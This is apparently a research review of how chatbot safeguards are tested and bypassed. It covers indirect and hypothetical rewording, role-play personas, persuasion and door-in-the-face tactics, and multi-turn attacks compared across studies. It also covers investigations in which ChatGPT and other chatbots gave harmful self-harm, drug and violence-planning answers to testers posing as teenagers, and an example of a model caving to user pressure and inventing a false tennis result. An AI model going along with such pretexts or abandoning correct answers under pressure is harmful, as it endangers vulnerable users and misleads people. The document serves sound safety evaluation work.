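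The researchers compare their method to indirect questioning in surveys. People are more willing to reveal sensitive information when a question is hypothetical or about somebody else, so an interviewer might ask what a person's colleagues do instead of what the person does.

On average, each rewritten request succeeded against 16.5 of the 22 models tested. OpenAI's o3 was the most resistant, with requests succeeding less than 20% of the time. The hypothetical signal worked without a detailed story. Luo and colleagues tried several defences, including telling the model to put safety before helpfulness and having a model analyse the user's intent before answering. Most defences had only a modest effect, and some increased the success rate.

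Luo and colleagues mainly counted a reply as successful if it contained no typical refusal phrases, a test that a vague or harmless answer can pass. They therefore had GPT-4 rate the practical usefulness of successful replies from the 12 most susceptible models on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.38, between a middling answer and a good one. Many replies contained usable material, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much.

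When a user rephrases a request as a wish to learn, the request itself can also change. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, all for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same subject. The models no longer refused 263 of them. A chatbot should probably answer such a request if the explanation leaves out the usable part. Similarly, a customer who asks why the garden shop's chatbot won't write essays is making a different request from one who asks it for an essay on lawnmowers.

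When a school pretext seems to work, the tester has to compare the reply with the original goal. If the customer wanted a 300-word essay and got a paragraph on what a good essay would cover, the pretext has changed the goal as well as the answer. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a model, and then human reviewers, check that each rewritten request kept its original intention.

### A fictional scene and a changed identity

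Zeng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of role-play. A user can describe an imaginary scene, such as an event in a novel, or ask the model to behave like a particular person. Many prompts do both, but the two kinds test different things.

A scene can move the content into a character's speech. The garden shop's chatbot might write a story in which a museum guide tells visitors about the history of the lawnmower. The guide's speech would contain the essay that the shop had told the chatbot not to write, and a reader could copy it out. A judge has to decide whether the content would be just as useful without the fiction. Similarly, OpenAI's rules treat disallowed content as the same content when it is disguised, for example in a code or a foreign language.

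A new identity changes who appears to be speaking and, in jailbreaks such as the DAN prompt, which rules that speaker follows. The retired gardener is a milder case because the role doesn't imply permission to ignore the shop's instructions. A chatbot that writes the essay in that role has lost track of an instruction that the role did not address.

The evidence on whether personas make chatbots less safe is mixed, and much of it concerns old models. Zeng and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues used personas in 2023 to make models more susceptible to harmful instructions. In 2025 Mustafa and colleagues found that role-play still worked on recent models that refused academic framings. But an older method that puts a role-play command before the request had only limited success when Luo and colleagues tested it on 22 models. They counted prompts that strayed from the original request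 as failures, which may have lowered the method's score. The method also uses only one style of command, so it is a narrow test of role-play.

The persuasion experiment provides some indirect evidence about newer models. In the published examples for authority and unity, both the persuasive prompt and its control cast the model as a student in an invented scene, and only the person asking for help changed. When a stranger asked, average compliance was 25% in one set of conversations and 23% in the other. It rose to 45% when a family member asked. When the question was asked with no scene or role, compliance was 47%. The researchers did not design the study to compare prompts with and without a role, and those prompts differ in several ways, but the figures show no sign that casting a model in a role makes it more compliant.

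### How far does the comparison with people go?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour. They say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they think the likeliest cause is training. Models learn from human text containing many examples of deference to experts and loyalty to family, and human reviewers then reward them for being polite and cooperative. Luo and colleagues also suggest that training on human text explains the effect of indirect questions, but they did not test this.

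Survey respondents may prefer an indirect question because it protects them from embarrassment or blame. A chatbot has no past misdeeds to hide, so if it answers a hypothetical question more freely, a simpler explanation is that the wording resembles questions it learned to answer.

Jordan tested the comparison with a technique called door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original experiment, published in 1975, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request. Later studies have confirmed the effect, although it is usually small, and psychologists still disagree about its cause. Some think people feel obliged to return a concession, while others point to guilt or to the contrast between the requests.

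Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, each calling for one negative opinion about a type of institution. In the door-in-the-face condition, Jordan first sent an exaggerated version that demanded a complete ranking, called it objectively correct and insulted anyone who disagreed. Four of Anthropic's models then became more willing to answer the original question. Opus 5 answered it 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when Jordan asked directly. Three models became less willing, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The other two showed no clear change.

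The nine models included all three from the persuasion experiment. Each of the three had become more compliant, at least slightly, under every one of Cialdini's principles, but none showed a clear door-in-the-face effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 became less willing by 16 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were the two that barely changed. The very different requests in the two studies may partly explain the contrast. Still, if models were generally susceptible to human persuasion, we wouldn't expect the technique to help with one company's models and backfire with another's.

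Jordan attributes this to models trying to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. A model that has refused only the insults and the claim to objectivity can then give a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to judge such institutions at all has to refuse again to stay consistent. This explanation doesn't require guilt or a sense of obligation. The technique was also tried on requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable. No model became significantly more willing to answer these requests, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

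## What does adapting over a conversation add?

When the garden shop's chatbot refuses to write an essay on lawnmowers, the tester can send a second message. The chatbot then reads that message along with the first request and its refusal. The tester has seen how the chatbot refused and can adjust the new message to fit. The chatbot also gets another chance to make a mistake, as it would if the tester had learned nothing and opened a new chat. An attack that succeeds on the fifth turn may therefore succeed because of the history, the information in the replies or the extra attempts. Most experiments change all three together, and researchers disagree about how much each one matters.

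### Six tactics compared

The test in which Kour and colleagues answered every reply with the same sentence was part of a larger comparison at IBM, which they posted in 2024. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account with the same scores. The models tested (Llama 2 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral) are now old, but the study is still useful because it gave different tactics the same goals and varied what the attacker and the target could see.

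The researchers sorted a collection of adversarial questions into 100 groups and took the most central question from each as a goal. In the main comparison, each model attacked a copy of itself that had no system prompt. The attacking model's instructions suggested impersonation, extreme politeness and creative purposes. The attacker often tried several of these in turn within one conversation, much as a tester does in the three-step escalation.

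Apart from the plain request, each tactic had up to five turns or attempts per goal. On the GPT-3.5 judge's five-point scale, a reply that declined or steered the user elsewhere scored 1, a warning or some general information scored 2, and full compliance scored 5. Only the highest score for each goal counted towards these averages:

| Tactic | How it works | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
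|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The attacker sends the goal once, with nothing added | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Repeated insistence | The goal comes first, then the same request for a different answer every time | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Goal stated first | The goal comes first, then messages that respond to the replies | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Goal concealed first | The attacker chooses its own opening and works towards the goal | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |
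| Fresh adapted attempts | The attacker uses all the earlier replies, but every message opens a new chat | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 2.54 |
| Concealed, with several candidates | The attacker tries five messages at each turn and keeps the one that drew the most harmful reply | 1.46 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 3.12 |

Most of these averages are low. Even GPT-3.5's highest average, 2.17, means at most 29 of the 100 goals could have reached a 5. The tactic that produced it sent the target 25 messages per goal, compared with five for the other multi-turn tactics, and used the judge to pick the best reply at every turn. Its lead over simple concealment was statistically significant on GPT-3.5 but not on Mixtral or the larger Llama.

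Two of the tactics differ mainly in whether the target can see the history. In both, the attacker starts with the bare goal and then writes each message with the whole exchange in view. In fresh attempts, the target sees only the latest message, as in Mend.io's standalone retries. Fresh attempts scored higher than continuing the conversation on all four models, including 1.89 against 1.23 on GPT-3.5. The attacker seems to have benefited from reading the replies but done worse when the target could see them too. However, the gap on the larger Llama was only 0.05, and the published significance tests do not cover this pair of tactics.

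Concealing the goal worked better than stating it on every model except the smaller Llama. When Mixtral attacked itself with a concealed goal, the most harmful reply often came on the first turn, so much of this advantage must come from the opening message rather than from adapting over the conversation. When the attacker stated the goal at once, the most harmful reply usually came on turns two to four. With either approach, the gains faded after three or four turns. The researchers had planned for ten turns but based their main results on five, because the later turns added too little to justify running them.

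The scores also depend on which model is attacking. With a concealed goal, GPT-3.5 as the target averaged 1.59 when attacked by itself and 1.83 when attacked by Mixtral. A low score may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a robust target.

### What a refusal leaves behind

The three-step escalation uses the opening that did worse in most of these tests. If the chatbot declines the polite request, its refusal stays in the history and may make the later framings less likely to work. A school-project pretext that fails there might have worked in a new chat.

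Jordan cites multilingual red-teaming by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. Goals that draw an immediate refusal are probably harder to achieve by any route, so the lower rate does not mean that the refusal caused the later attempts to fail.

An early refusal seems to hinder attacks on some models more than others. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained an attacking model on five-turn conversations and tracked refusals in the first two turns. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed after an early refusal, but attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

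Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested more directly whether a history of failed attempts hinders an attack. They ran two automated attacks on 159 harmful goals for five turns, then continued the unsuccessful attempts for five more. The six targets included recent models from OpenAI and Google. Continuing from the full failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points for one attack and 14.2 for the other. Continuing from a shortened history that kept the best progress raised it by 17.4 and 19.2 points.

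A failed history can contain unhelpful prompts as well as refusals, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of a refusal. To find the shortened history, the researchers also had to replay parts of the conversation, which gave the target extra chances to comply. Still, the shorter history worked better for every combination of attack and target. A tester who always continues in the same chat may underestimate how often the chatbot can fail.

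### Starting small and starting large

The foot-in-the-door technique, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described in 1966, starts with a small request that most people grant and moves on to a larger one. The door-in-the-face technique does the opposite, retreating from a large request to a smaller one.

At the garden shop, a tester using the foot-in-the-door technique might ask for one sentence about early mowers and then for the essay. A tester using door-in-the-face might ask for a whole book on mowers, accept the refusal and then ask for 300 words. In the three-step escalation, the request stays the same size and only its framing changes, so it is neither technique. But it can turn into foot-in-the-door by accident, as it did when the chatbot gave two sentences for the school project and the tester built on that small concession by asking for more.

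Attacks that start with a small request often succeed against language models. Jordan cites attacks that move from innocuous to harmful requests and succeed 84% to 94% of the time on average. The commitment principle in the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues was also a foot-in-the-door technique, with an easier request coming first. It raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%, though the model's agreement to the easier request was scripted.

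Jordan's own experiment, from August 2026, was mainly about door-in-the-face, but its design also shows what other kinds of earlier exchange do. Each of the 60 requests for a negative opinion went to nine models in four conditions, ten times in each:

- alone, as the first message
- after the exaggerated version of the same request
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
- after the exaggerated version of a request on a different topic

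Two judge models from other companies then had to agree that the final reply complied. These are the compliance rates for the first three conditions:

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the exaggerated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
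| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. The contrast is clearest for GPT-5 mini, because both studies used the same fixed version of it. Starting with an easier request of the same kind doubled its compliance, while starting with a neutral question on the same topic cut it by three-quarters. The requests in the two studies were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an earlier exchange helps only if it sets a precedent for the later request.

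The fourth condition separates the effect of the retreat from the effect of having just refused. After refusing a request on a different topic, five models became significantly less willing to answer, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. All nine models were more willing after refusing a request on the same topic than after refusing one on a different topic, although for some the difference was under a point. So the retreat seems to make every model a little more willing to answer, and the models differ mostly in how they respond to having just refused.

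In people, door-in-the-face works best within a single interaction, without a delay and for a good cause, and it can backfire if the opening request is too extreme. People who notice the tactic also tend to trust the person using it less. The models gave no sign of noticing it, as none of the 5,400 replies that followed the exaggerated requests mentioned a persuasion tactic. But all 60 questions asked for the same kind of opinion, and Jordan chose only ones that Opus 5 had refused at least once. The results may not apply to a request for an essay, let alone for something dangerous.

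### Is it the conversation or the extra attempts?

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the larger gains from using more than one turn. Its attacking model rewrites a harmful request, then uses each refusal to revise the next attempt. It succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. It reached 54% against GPT-4o mini. The researchers think that long conversations weaken a model's defences and let the attacker steer gradually towards the goal.

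Extra attempts alone could explain the result. The attack stops at its first success, so each extra turn is another attempt, and at least one of five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. That calculation assumes that all the goals are equally hard, which they surely aren't, so adapting over the conversation may still have helped. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to give the single-turn attack five fresh attempts as well.

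In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that longer attacks succeeded more often even when the attacker did not respond to the target. They compared 10,389 prewritten attack scripts, each two to six messages long, with single-message attacks that had the same goals. The scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with length. For one type of goal, the success rate of six-message scripts was 44.8 percentage points higher than that of single messages.

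This comparison favours the scripts in several ways. Song and colleagues had selected the scripts for working against a panel of models, and a different program wrote the single messages. The 44.8-point figure also comes from the five types of goal on which single messages did worst, so almost any alternative would look good. The study shows that these scripts were effective, but is weaker evidence that their length was the reason.

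The same study shows how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. Song and colleagues sent each script to the targets up to ten times. According to one judge, 68% of the scripts worked against Llama 3.1 8B on a single try, 91% worked at least once in five tries and 94% at least once in ten. An older set of scripts went from 7% on one try to 34% within ten. The scripts weren't changed between attempts, so these gains come entirely from chance variation in the replies.

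Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested what the conversation adds by removing it. They took the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had published and combined the red-teamer's messages from each into a single message, leaving out the chatbot's replies. They tried three simple layouts for the combined message and compared each with a replay of the original conversation.

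| Target | Original conversation | Each layout by itself | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The best of the three layouts beat the conversation on every model, but that gives the condensed version three chances and the conversation only one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could not always know which layout to choose. If we compare each layout separately, the single message did better in six of the twelve comparisons and the conversation did better in the other six. By this fairer comparison, condensing a conversation makes little difference on average, although it clearly helped against Mistral and hurt against Llama.

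Even that is notable, because the back-and-forth was often unnecessary once somebody had written the messages. But the red-teamers had developed those messages by talking to other chatbots and reading their replies. The replays sent the same messages whatever the new target said. The experiment therefore compares two ways of delivering a finished attack and gives little evidence of how useful the replies were in creating it. One tactic, telling the model to continue from its own refusal, did seem to need a real conversation.

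Wei and colleagues measured how much of a successful conversation the attacker still needs afterwards. Suppose the garden shop's chatbot wrote the essay after four messages. To apply their method, the tester would send the last message alone in a new chat, then the last two, and so on, until the chatbot did about as well as before. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages k that meets the condition

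ṽₖ ≥ v − ε

Here v is the original score, ṽₖ is the score from the last k messages, and ε is the small drop in score the researchers allow. If the gardener role-play works on its own, the effective horizon is one message out of four.

For two automated attacks, roughly the last half of a successful conversation was enough on average to get the same result. The average was 51% of the messages among 111 successful five-turn conversations, and more than half of the successful two-turn conversations needed only the final message. The researchers point out that the earlier messages may still have been necessary for discovering the later ones.

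He and colleagues reached a similar figure by removing one exchange at a time from the middle or beginning of a conversation and generating the final reply again. In successful conversations, 52.9% of the exchanges were redundant, while removing any one of the other 47.1% made the attack fail. The true share of redundant exchanges could be lower, because the replies that came after a deleted exchange stayed in the history and may have preserved some of its influence.

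Given these results, the disagreement is smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Replies help an attacker work out what to write, and repeated attempts help whether or not the attacker learns anything. There is weaker evidence that a long visible history adds much beyond that, though nearly half of the exchanges that He and colleagues removed did matter. Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks under equal limits and found that the method of writing messages explained most of the differences, and that success partly depended on how much searching the attacker could do.

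### Fixed scripts and adaptive tests

A fixed script sends every target the same messages, so it takes few resources to run and makes models easy to compare, but it goes out of date. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed scripts with attackers that learned from the target, using two harmless tasks and one jailbreaking task.

One of the harmless tasks was to make a model abandon a correct answer. In a published example, the Qwen3-8B model correctly says that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. The attacker claims to have found sources that disagree, and the model repeats its answer. A test that ended there would have recorded a pass. The attacker then insists that Alexander Zverev won and demands an apology. The model apologises, says that it made a mistake and invents a final in which Zverev beat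 Djokovic.

The 73 fixed scripts for this task came from a benchmark released in February 2024. They made an older Mistral model fail 20.6% of the time, but four newer models failed in only 0% to 1.4% of cases. Attackers trained against each target succeeded 45% of the time on average across the same five models. The newer models still made this kind of mistake, but the old scripts almost never triggered it.

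The trained attackers averaged 77% on the jailbreaking task and 19% on the other harmless task, which was to make a model forget a preference that the user had mentioned earlier. These averages use the better of a one-turn and a two-turn attacker for each target. On the memory task, fixed scripts did better overall, at 25%, because they still worked well on the three smallest models. They succeeded against the two largest only 5% of the time, compared with 13% and 16% for the trained attackers. Fixed scripts can therefore still find some weaknesses after they have stopped finding others.

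"Adaptive" has a broader meaning here than in the three-step escalation. Huang and colleagues trained their attacker on the target with a few thousand messages, rewarding it for each success. A tester at a chat window has perhaps a dozen messages and no training process. The training mattered a great deal, because the same attacking model with similar instructions but no training made the targets abandon a correct answer less than 3% of the time. Once trained, the attacker tended to repeat one pattern that worked, so in practice it had found a new script suited to that target.

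More turns did not reliably help these attackers either. The two-turn version did better than the one-turn version on all five models in the memory task but worse on four of the five in the jailbreaking task. Against one Qwen3 model, its jailbreaking success rate was 30.1%, compared with 96.0% for the one-turn version. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer conversations make training harder because it is difficult to determine which of the attacker's messages led to the reward.

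## What happened when testers tried this on real chatbots?

In five investigations published in 2025 and 2026, campaigners, academics and journalists tested public chatbots, often posing as 13-year-olds, by asking about self-harm, eating disorders, drugs or violence. Some testers claimed an innocent purpose after a chatbot refused, while others never gave one. Several of the largest numbers come from testers who simply asked, although news stories tend to present all the results as evidence that safeguards are easy to trick.

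### A presentation, a friend or a school project

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the report *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts for invented American 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 questions for each account and allowed up to two hours to get through them. They also accepted ChatGPT's offers of further help when they thought this might lead to new harmful content.

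The researchers posed as teenagers and had no script for what to say after a refusal. When ChatGPT refused a question, they tried saying that the information was for a presentation, a friend or a school project, which is the second step of the three-step escalation. Once ChatGPT had accepted a pretext, it continued on that basis with few reminders. The researchers suspected that its memory of the conversation and of earlier chats made this easier.

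By the end, ChatGPT had given a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 questions (75%). The researchers defined "harmful" as able to result in injury or unsafe behaviour. The earliest harmful answers they list came two minutes after registration on two accounts and 20 minutes after on the third. ChatGPT occasionally flagged a question as a possible breach of its content policy, but in one such case it answered several minutes later anyway, so detecting a problem in one part of the system did not stop another part from replying. OpenAI took no action against any of the three accounts.

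Journalists at the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. Their story, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), reports that ChatGPT typically gave warnings and then provided detailed, personalised plans. Their review gives a second source for the campaigners' description of the chats.

But the researchers don't say how many of the 45 harmful answers needed a pretext. Some questions may have drawn a harmful answer without one, so the 75% doesn't measure how often saying "for a presentation" works. Their printed example of the tactic ends just after ChatGPT offers to help present the subject responsibly, so readers can't see whether it went on to give any of the information it had first refused to provide.

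### Where the 53% comes from

The report's headline figure, that 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were judged harmful, comes from a separate test. The researchers sent each of the 60 questions to OpenAI's API 20 times and labelled every reply by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| Subject | Harmful replies | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 264 | 66% |
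| Substance abuse | 198 | 50% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 176 | 44% |

The presentation pretext had little effect on the 53% figure. The report's introduction could easily suggest otherwise, because right after giving the figure it adds that a phrase about a presentation was enough to get past the safeguards. Only one of the 60 questions listed in the appendix mentions a presentation or an educational purpose, and it accounts for 20 of the 1,200 replies. Without it, the rate would be between 52.4% and 54.1%, depending on how many of those 20 replies were harmful.

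Not all of the other 59 questions are direct. Several ask what people in general do, and a few ask for a poem or a social media post. But the API test involved no second message, so nobody responded to a refusal by giving a new purpose. The 53% mostly measures how the model responded to direct requests. That is arguably worse for OpenAI, since users often needed no trick, but the figure gives almost no information about reframing.

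In the same data, whether a reply was harmful depended little on chance. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, 36 of the questions drew at least one harmful reply in 20 tries and 24 never did. All 638 harmful replies therefore came from those 36 questions, making up 89% of their 720 replies. A pretext could add very little to that rate, so the 24 questions that the model consistently handled safely would have been a much better test of one.

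In the app, where the researchers could use pretexts, nine more questions got a harmful answer. The pretexts, the longer conversations, or the app's own settings may each explain part of that difference.

The label "harmful" also covers answers to a wide range of questions, from ones no chatbot should answer for a child to ones whose answers would appear in a health textbook. Whether answering the second kind is harmful depends largely on who is asking. The API requests did not include the registered age of the three accounts, although some questions mentioned school or parents.

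OpenAI did not directly address the findings, according to MarketBeat, but said it was working on ChatGPT's ability to recognise emotional distress.

### Harmful intent first, an academic purpose second

Many of the chatbot answers to the invented teenagers could be excused because the teenagers had not said why they were asking. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025), at Northeastern University, instead began each conversation with a user who expressed an intention to harm themselves. Later messages presented the same inquiry as academic or hypothetical. The user never took back the original statement or claimed to have been doing research all along.

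The researchers wrote two scripts, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. They developed both by hand, trying different phrasings and orders on several models. During the tests they changed the wording slightly to suit some chatbots, and they stopped early when a chatbot kept refusing. They ran the scripts on six products:

| Product | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
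|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), paid | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o), free | Held | Held |
| Perplexity | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

According to the paper's introduction, five models failed at least one script, but the results support only the four in this table. The paid version of ChatGPT failed both scripts and the free version failed neither, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

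In the suicide conversation, the paid version of ChatGPT had been answering questions, then refused one. It resumed answering when the user repeated that the purpose was academic. That message added no new argument or evidence, so the exchange comes close to isolating the effect of a stated purpose. In the self-harm conversation, Perplexity began giving general information at the second message, before the user had mentioned any academic purpose, so the pretext can't fully explain that failure.

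The failures also differed greatly in seriousness. A practising doctor reviewed claims and calculations from the chatbots and confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm. Claude, however, gave no explicit methods or tools, and the researchers say it never went beyond high-level academic information. Gemini refused to compile a list of examples and offered a broad overview. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no quantitative threshold for a failure. A judge who counted only specific instructions might well have passed Claude, which would leave three failures on the self-harm script. The researchers also report only one outcome for each product and script, with no count of repeated runs, so the results don't show how often a second attempt would have ended differently.

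The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic before publication. The companies acknowledged receipt, but the paper records no further reply. It also leaves out the wording of the strongest attacks.

Schoene and Canca suggest two possible explanations for the failures. A model might lose track of the user's first statement, which they consider unlikely because the chatbots kept track of other parts of the conversation, or it might give more weight to the academic purpose than to the earlier intention. They argue that once a user has disclosed an imminent risk, a chatbot's safety response should be much harder to undo. That would have helped with these two scripts, but they concede that it wouldn't help when a user gives an academic reason from the start. It also wouldn't help with the three-step escalation, because the user never discloses such a risk.

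### Would-be attackers with no cover story

Testers in the next investigation also gave chatbots plenty of reason for suspicion, but they did not then offer an innocent purpose for their requests. In late 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots they tested as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The results came out in March 2026.

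The 18 scenarios were split evenly between the United States and Ireland. According to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, the simulated teenagers first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally asked more specific questions about places and weapons. Unlike the school-project pretext, this escalation gave the chatbot a better reason to refuse at each step, so a system that took the conversation into account should have become more cautious as it went on.

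The researchers collected 720 replies, an average of four for each chatbot in each scenario. The Irish Examiner reported that the chatbots enabled violence in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged it in 12%. If those categories don't overlap, roughly 13% of replies did neither, perhaps because the chatbot declined without trying to change the user's mind.

The chatbots varied widely around this average. Eight of the ten were typically willing to help. My AI and Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude did so in 76% of its replies. If every chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other nine discouraged the user only about 5% of the time on average. Claude's results suggest that a commercial chatbot could recognise these conversations as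 dangerous.

Such replies are hard to judge. The location of a public building is harmless to give to almost anyone who asks, and a chatbot that refused to give it out would be useless. Giving it to this user is a failure because of what the user has already said. OpenAI's policy for safe completions makes the same distinction. A judge who saw only the final reply might pass many answers that a judge who saw the whole conversation would fail.

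OpenAI objected that the study was flawed. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as striking but apparently "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". The criticism of scope is fair. Eighteen scenarios written by campaigners and journalists are a small sample of the ways a dangerous conversation could develop, and a 75% average across ten very different products doesn't describe any one of them. But the gap between Claude and most of the others is too wide for small changes in the scenarios to close.

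Companies can also flag worrying use, ban accounts and alert the police, and a tester who looks only at a chatbot's replies can't see whether these safeguards work. The Center's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, refers to a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and the company had banned the account months earlier, but it had not alerted the police.

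As recently as May 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got past safeguards against planning attacks in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

### A teenage mode for ChatGPT

ChatGPT changed considerably after the first investigation. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after *Fake Friend* appeared. In January 2026 it said it would predict which users were under 18 and automatically give them a different experience. On August 18, 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features switched on for users aged 13 to 17. These changes followed the Center's criticism, but OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over harm to users, so their timing doesn't show what prompted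 them.

Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran a large set of prompts on teenage ChatGPT accounts in July and early August, before the launch. They repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterward, testing more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the new mode until it had fixed the problems.

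Several safeguards held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, adds that it generally did not give instructions that would facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The failures mostly concerned what ChatGPT should do besides refusing, such as noticing a crisis, sending the user to somebody who could help, or telling a parent. OpenAI disputed nearly all of them:

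| Safeguard | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | None on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in conversations of up to an hour | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that the testers thought necessary | The company's larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources for users under 18 |
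| Age prediction | Adult accounts never switched to the teenage mode, even after the user claimed to be 13 | A prediction needs several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protection in the meantime |
| Study Hours, when chats start in a tutoring mode | Users could leave the mode by deleting a prefix | This flexibility is intentional |

A spokesperson said that OpenAI did not believe the tests accurately reflected "how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice".

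OpenAI and the Institute could both be right about crisis referrals. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who works at the Institute, reports its results for a fixed set of prompts. Among prompts that the Institute's clinical reviewers had flagged as needing a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI's data describe how often real users saw hotline resources, which could rise because more teenagers raised the subject or because the company displayed the resources in less serious conversations. The Institute's comparison is better suited to showing whether the same message received a different answer, but it can't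 show how the new mode performed across all conversations.

The dispute over parental alerts is easier to check against other evidence. Fowler replied that the testers also saw failures well after the linking period. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations, and the Institute inferred that alerts depended on a long history. Later that October, however, the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate) repeated its own test of ChatGPT. The researchers linked four new pairs of accounts and waited at least a day before starting.

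Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that the British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, even though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. A slow link can't explain the missing alerts. An alert doesn't require a long account history either, because the British and Irish accounts had none. Trained reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to contact a parent, so the difference could lie with the reviewers or with the software that passes conversations to them.

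Some other disagreements are about what a safeguard is for. The Institute considers Study Hours flawed because users can easily leave it, while OpenAI says it never meant the feature to keep them in. The dispute over the age test is similar. OpenAI has good reason not to rely on a user's stated age, since people can claim to be older or younger than they are. But over a week the testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts that suggested a teenager was writing, and a real 13-year-old in the same position would have lacked the full protections all that time.

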